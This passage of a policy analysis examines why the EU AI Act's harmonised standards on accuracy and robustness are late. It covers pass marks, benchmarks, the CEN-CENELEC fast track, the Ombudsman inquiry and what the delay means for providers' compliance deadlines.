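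A stricter procedure can do much better without a sector standard. It could require the provider to fix a pass mark before testing, to report recall and precision whenever one outcome is rare, and to show that the lower end of the interval reaches the mark. With a pass mark of 75% recall, the melanoma system would fail, because its interval starts at 71%. The assessor still couldn't reject a pass mark of 50% as too low.

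*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a formula to fill this gap. The required level is either a floor for the domain or the provider's claimed level minus a declared tolerance, whichever is higher. If a provider claims 90% with a tolerance of 3 points, and the floor is 85%, the system has to reach 87%. If the provider claims only 60%, the system still has to reach 85%. The formula makes the judgement visible and checkable, but it doesn't supply the floor, which the paper suggests taking from a published benchmark or the harmonised standard itself.

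A strict procedure is less useful to the assessor for robustness. The assessor can check that the provider ran its tests and met its own limits, but will struggle to notice a perturbation that the provider never thought of. For example, a provider that tested its medical imaging software on only one brand of scanner can present a report with no failures. If the assessor had a list of perturbations to test for in medical imaging, they would see at once that other scanners were missing.

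The case for the layered approach is therefore stronger on robustness, at least in sectors where equipment and failures are well understood. Its lists would need regular updating, though, and the repository wouldn't fully solve this. Tamponi and colleagues intend providers' contributions to be informative only, so following the newest advice there would not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

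### What has the Commission done about benchmarks?

A benchmark is a shared test with fixed tasks and scoring, and good ones could provide some of the missing minimum levels. Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage their development "as appropriate", working with interested organisations such as authorities for metrology (the science of measurement). Recital 74 says it should also work with international partners. The duty is light because the Commission doesn't have to produce any benchmarks itself and the paragraph sets no deadline.

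Few results are visible so far. In April 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks. In November Punzi and colleagues included questions in their checklist for recruitment systems on whether the provider had looked for "EU-approved benchmarks" and whether it could update its metrics if new ones appeared.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) is a study of benchmarks written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it concerns general-purpose AI models, which fall under a different part of the Act.

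Researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC) reviewed about 110 studies that criticise benchmarking practice. They looked at benchmarks that run as software without direct human involvement, and sorted the problems into nine groups. According to the JRC's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a summary of the review, many benchmarks don't measure what they are claimed to measure, and some lack a clear definition of what they are meant to measure. Others serve to advertise a product, which discourages self-criticism. Some stop being informative because the best models get nearly everything right.

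This is a review of other people's criticisms, and the summary doesn't estimate what share of benchmarks is faulty. The first problem could still arise in a high-risk use such as recruitment. A benchmark built from past hiring decisions would measure how closely the software agrees with past recruiters, including their prejudices, rather than whether the applicants it shortlists could do the job.

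The researchers recommend clearly defined tasks and metrics, regular updates, and safeguards against developers who tune their models to the test. They also want policymakers to help assess which benchmarks can be trusted. A benchmark can become outdated much faster than a European standard can change, so Parts 4 and 5 should probably set conditions that any benchmark must meet rather than name particular ones.

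## Why is the standard late, and what does the delay change?

The Commission first asked for the standard in May 2023 and wanted it by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the Commission's second one, August 2026. As of December 2026, neither Part 4 (accuracy) nor Part 5 (robustness) appears to have a draft open for public comment.

### From the first request to the restart

The first request came more than a year before the AI Act was final, so the experts began with a legal text that could still change. The working draft of the trustworthiness framework reached national experts only in November 2024, five months before the deadline.

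In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. A dozen officials, including some from the Joint Research Centre, commented on the texts using a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The checklist covers, among other things, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. According to the Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. These were basic problems, and the deadline was two months away. The reply discusses the drafts as a group, so it isn't clear how the accuracy and robustness draft compared with the rest.

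The second request followed in June 2025. According to the timeline in the Council of the EU presentation, its deadline fell in the same month that the high-risk obligations were then due to apply. Providers would have had almost no time to use the standard even if it had been delivered on time.

After the framework was split, the draft on accuracy and robustness moved quickly for a few months. A new calendar, presented at JTC 21's November 2025 plenary, set strict time limits for resolving comments. ETUC reported that the enquiry on prEN 18229-2 should open on 11 February 2026, though the calendar's dates were subject to regular updates. The working group reviewed the last requests for reconsideration on 28 and 30 January. ETUC wrote in February that the final text was due to go next to the Commission, which now checks every requested standard before its enquiry.

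Little public information exists about what happened next. The Serbian registry lists Part 2 at stage 20.60, the close of a comment period, on 6 January 2026, and at stage 30.99 on 5 May 2026. In the international stage codes, 30.99 means that a committee draft can move on to enquiry. But the registry still shows 20.60 as the current stage, so 5 May may have been a planned date. No enquiry on accuracy and robustness seems to have followed. By July, Part 2 covered transparency instead, and in August accuracy and robustness started again as Parts 4 and 5.

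### How other drafts got further

Only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, is known to have reached the Official Journal. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to design, test and document its systems.

The enquiry on prEN 18286 closed in January 2026. The draft failed because too few national members voted in favour, whether counted by number or weighted by population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a response to them, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the disputes. A formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh's entry for the standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. They announced its publication at the end of that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

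The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert lists it as applicable as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026, while Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is some way behind. The working group went through more than 400 requests for reconsideration and finished its text in December 2025. A German edition followed in June 2026, but DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) page now marks it as withdrawn, with no reason given. The draft on logging reached enquiry in May 2026, about four months later than planned, and the one on human oversight reached it by August.

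In late 2025 the Commission reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity, the other subject of Article 15, and identified improvements the draft would need before it could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team responded with what ETUC called "a comprehensive redrafting exercise".

The first standard to get through was probably first because it concerns an organisation's procedures, and other industries have long experience with quality management. Parts 4 and 5, by contrast, have to specify how well an AI system must work and how to test it.

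### The October 2025 fast track

Normally a draft goes to enquiry, the committee revises it in response to the comments, and the national members then hold a formal vote on the revised text. In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted a quicker procedure for the AI Act standards, which they hoped would make them available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, it works as follows:

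1. A small group of experts who are already active in JTC 21 finishes six of the most delayed drafts.
2. Each draft goes to its working group "for information and final comments".
3. The draft goes to public enquiry in the usual way.
4. If the enquiry vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and publish the standard. JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately.

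The last step can leave known flaws in the standard. If a national body voted in favour but pointed out that a rule for choosing metrics doesn't work for rare diseases, the rule would stay in the first edition, which the Commission might cite.

CEN-CENELEC didn't name the six drafts. According to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), they concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias. At the time, prEN 18229-2 was one of the two parts of the trustworthiness framework, and ETUC reported in December that work on both parts was speeding up significantly. prEN 18229-2 was therefore probably among the six, but there is no public confirmation.

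Several committee members objected. CMS reports that critics said a smaller drafting group and compressed steps weaken the "core principle of consensus", and that some drafters expected serious harm to standardisation. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measure is exceptional and temporary, that the working groups still see each draft, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

The reply is convincing about who can comment, but less convincing about what comments can achieve. The working group sees a nearly finished text, and comments at the enquiry don't change the first edition if the vote is positive. National members can still vote no, and the case of EN 18286 shows that they are willing to. The dispute has made little difference to the accuracy and robustness standard so far, because no draft of it has reached the enquiry.

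### What caused the delay?

Commission representatives told the November 2025 plenary that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The presentation to EU governments two months earlier emphasized other causes: the technical complexity of standards that are the first of their kind, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who were new to drafting standards.

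The two accounts are compatible. JTC 21 had 195 participants eligible for its 2025 membership survey, but it seems to have had too few who understood both the technology and how to write a standard. On accuracy and robustness in particular, the drafters' public appeal for experts supports the Commission's explanation.

Adam Leon Smith adds in a Substack post about the delays that the Commission wants standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". This seems especially true of robustness, where a provider may not know which disturbances to test. Smith also notes that harmonised standards in other fields have been late.

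All of these explanations except the appeal for experts concern the programme as a whole. Nobody has publicly explained why the combined draft on accuracy and robustness disappeared between February and August 2026. My best guess is that the Commission assessed it negatively, because the draft was about to go to the Commission when the public record ends, and the cybersecurity draft had recently been assessed negatively. But the committee may instead have decided that the two subjects needed separate documents.

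### What the Ombudsman asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, has challenged the secrecy of the process. It complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents. It argued that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so they should be written as openly as other EU law.

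The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the rule does not cover drafts and minutes. It added that disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, and that its only record of the experts' affiliations was the national body that appointed each of them. On the balance of interests, it cited the 2025 survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey had 146 responses, and ETUC cautions that they may not be representative.

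On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more transparent. The request isn't binding, but if the Commission follows it, outsiders might at least learn why the February 2026 draft never reached enquiry.

### New dates for high-risk systems

The delay has already changed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk obligations, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before that date. The obligations now apply from:

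- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices

The recitals list late standards as one reason for the postponement, along with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have linked the start of the obligations to the availability of standards and other support. The final law has fixed dates instead, so Article 15 will apply even if Parts 4 and 5 don't exist.

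If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the new requirements apply to it, the provider can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment firm that releases its software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the accuracy requirements until its next major redesign.

The delay may also hold up standards for particular sectors. The regulation calls for standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws and build on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal. No harmonised standard on accuracy and robustness has been cited there yet.

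### What can a provider rely on without a cited standard?

A provider can always show compliance directly by justifying its own choices under Article 15. The Spanish AESIA guides and the ISO/IEC standards can help with this, and so could an enquiry draft of Part 4, but none of them gives a presumption of conformity. EN 18286 gives one for the quality management system, but it doesn't establish that a particular product is accurate enough.

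For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment whether or not a standard exists. Under Article 43, however, providers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need an independent assessment body, so the missing standards could make compliance slower and more expensive for them.

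Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself, under Article 41. They give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. A provider that doesn't follow them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so they are harder to ignore than a standard. The Commission can adopt them only if two conditions hold:

- The standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that doesn't comply with the request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights.
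- The Official Journal has cited no harmonised standard on the subject, and no citation is likely within a reasonable period.

The missed August 2026 deadline appears to satisfy the first condition for accuracy and robustness. The second depends on how long a "reasonable period" is. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning common specifications at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards it found unsatisfactory. Guidance would be quicker to produce but wouldn't give a presumption of conformity.

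### Could the standards be ready by December 2027?

Neither Part 4 nor Part 5 has a public target date. The Annex III obligations apply in just under twelve months, and those for regulated products in almost twenty. The progress of other drafts gives a rough idea of how long the two parts would take once the working group has a finished text.

| Step | Time an earlier draft took |
|---|---|
| From final working group text to enquiry | about 4 months (logging) |
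| Enquiry | 12 weeks (ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems) |
| Revision and formal vote, if the enquiry fails | about 5½ months (EN 18286) |
| From adoption to citation | about 3 months (EN 18286) |

If a draft passes its enquiry at the first attempt, these steps take about ten months, so the working group would have to finish the text by early February 2027 for the standard to be cited by 2 December. If the enquiry fails, as it did for EN 18286, the steps take between fifteen and sixteen months. Even a text finished today would then miss the December date and reach the Official Journal around March 2028, in time only for regulated products.

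These estimates are rough. The logging draft lost two of its three subjects while it waited for enquiry, which may have delayed it, and Parts 4 and 5 may be able to reuse much of the January 2026 text. But even on the faster route, providers of recruitment software would probably see the final standard only shortly before they had to comply, and have to prepare from the enquiry draft.
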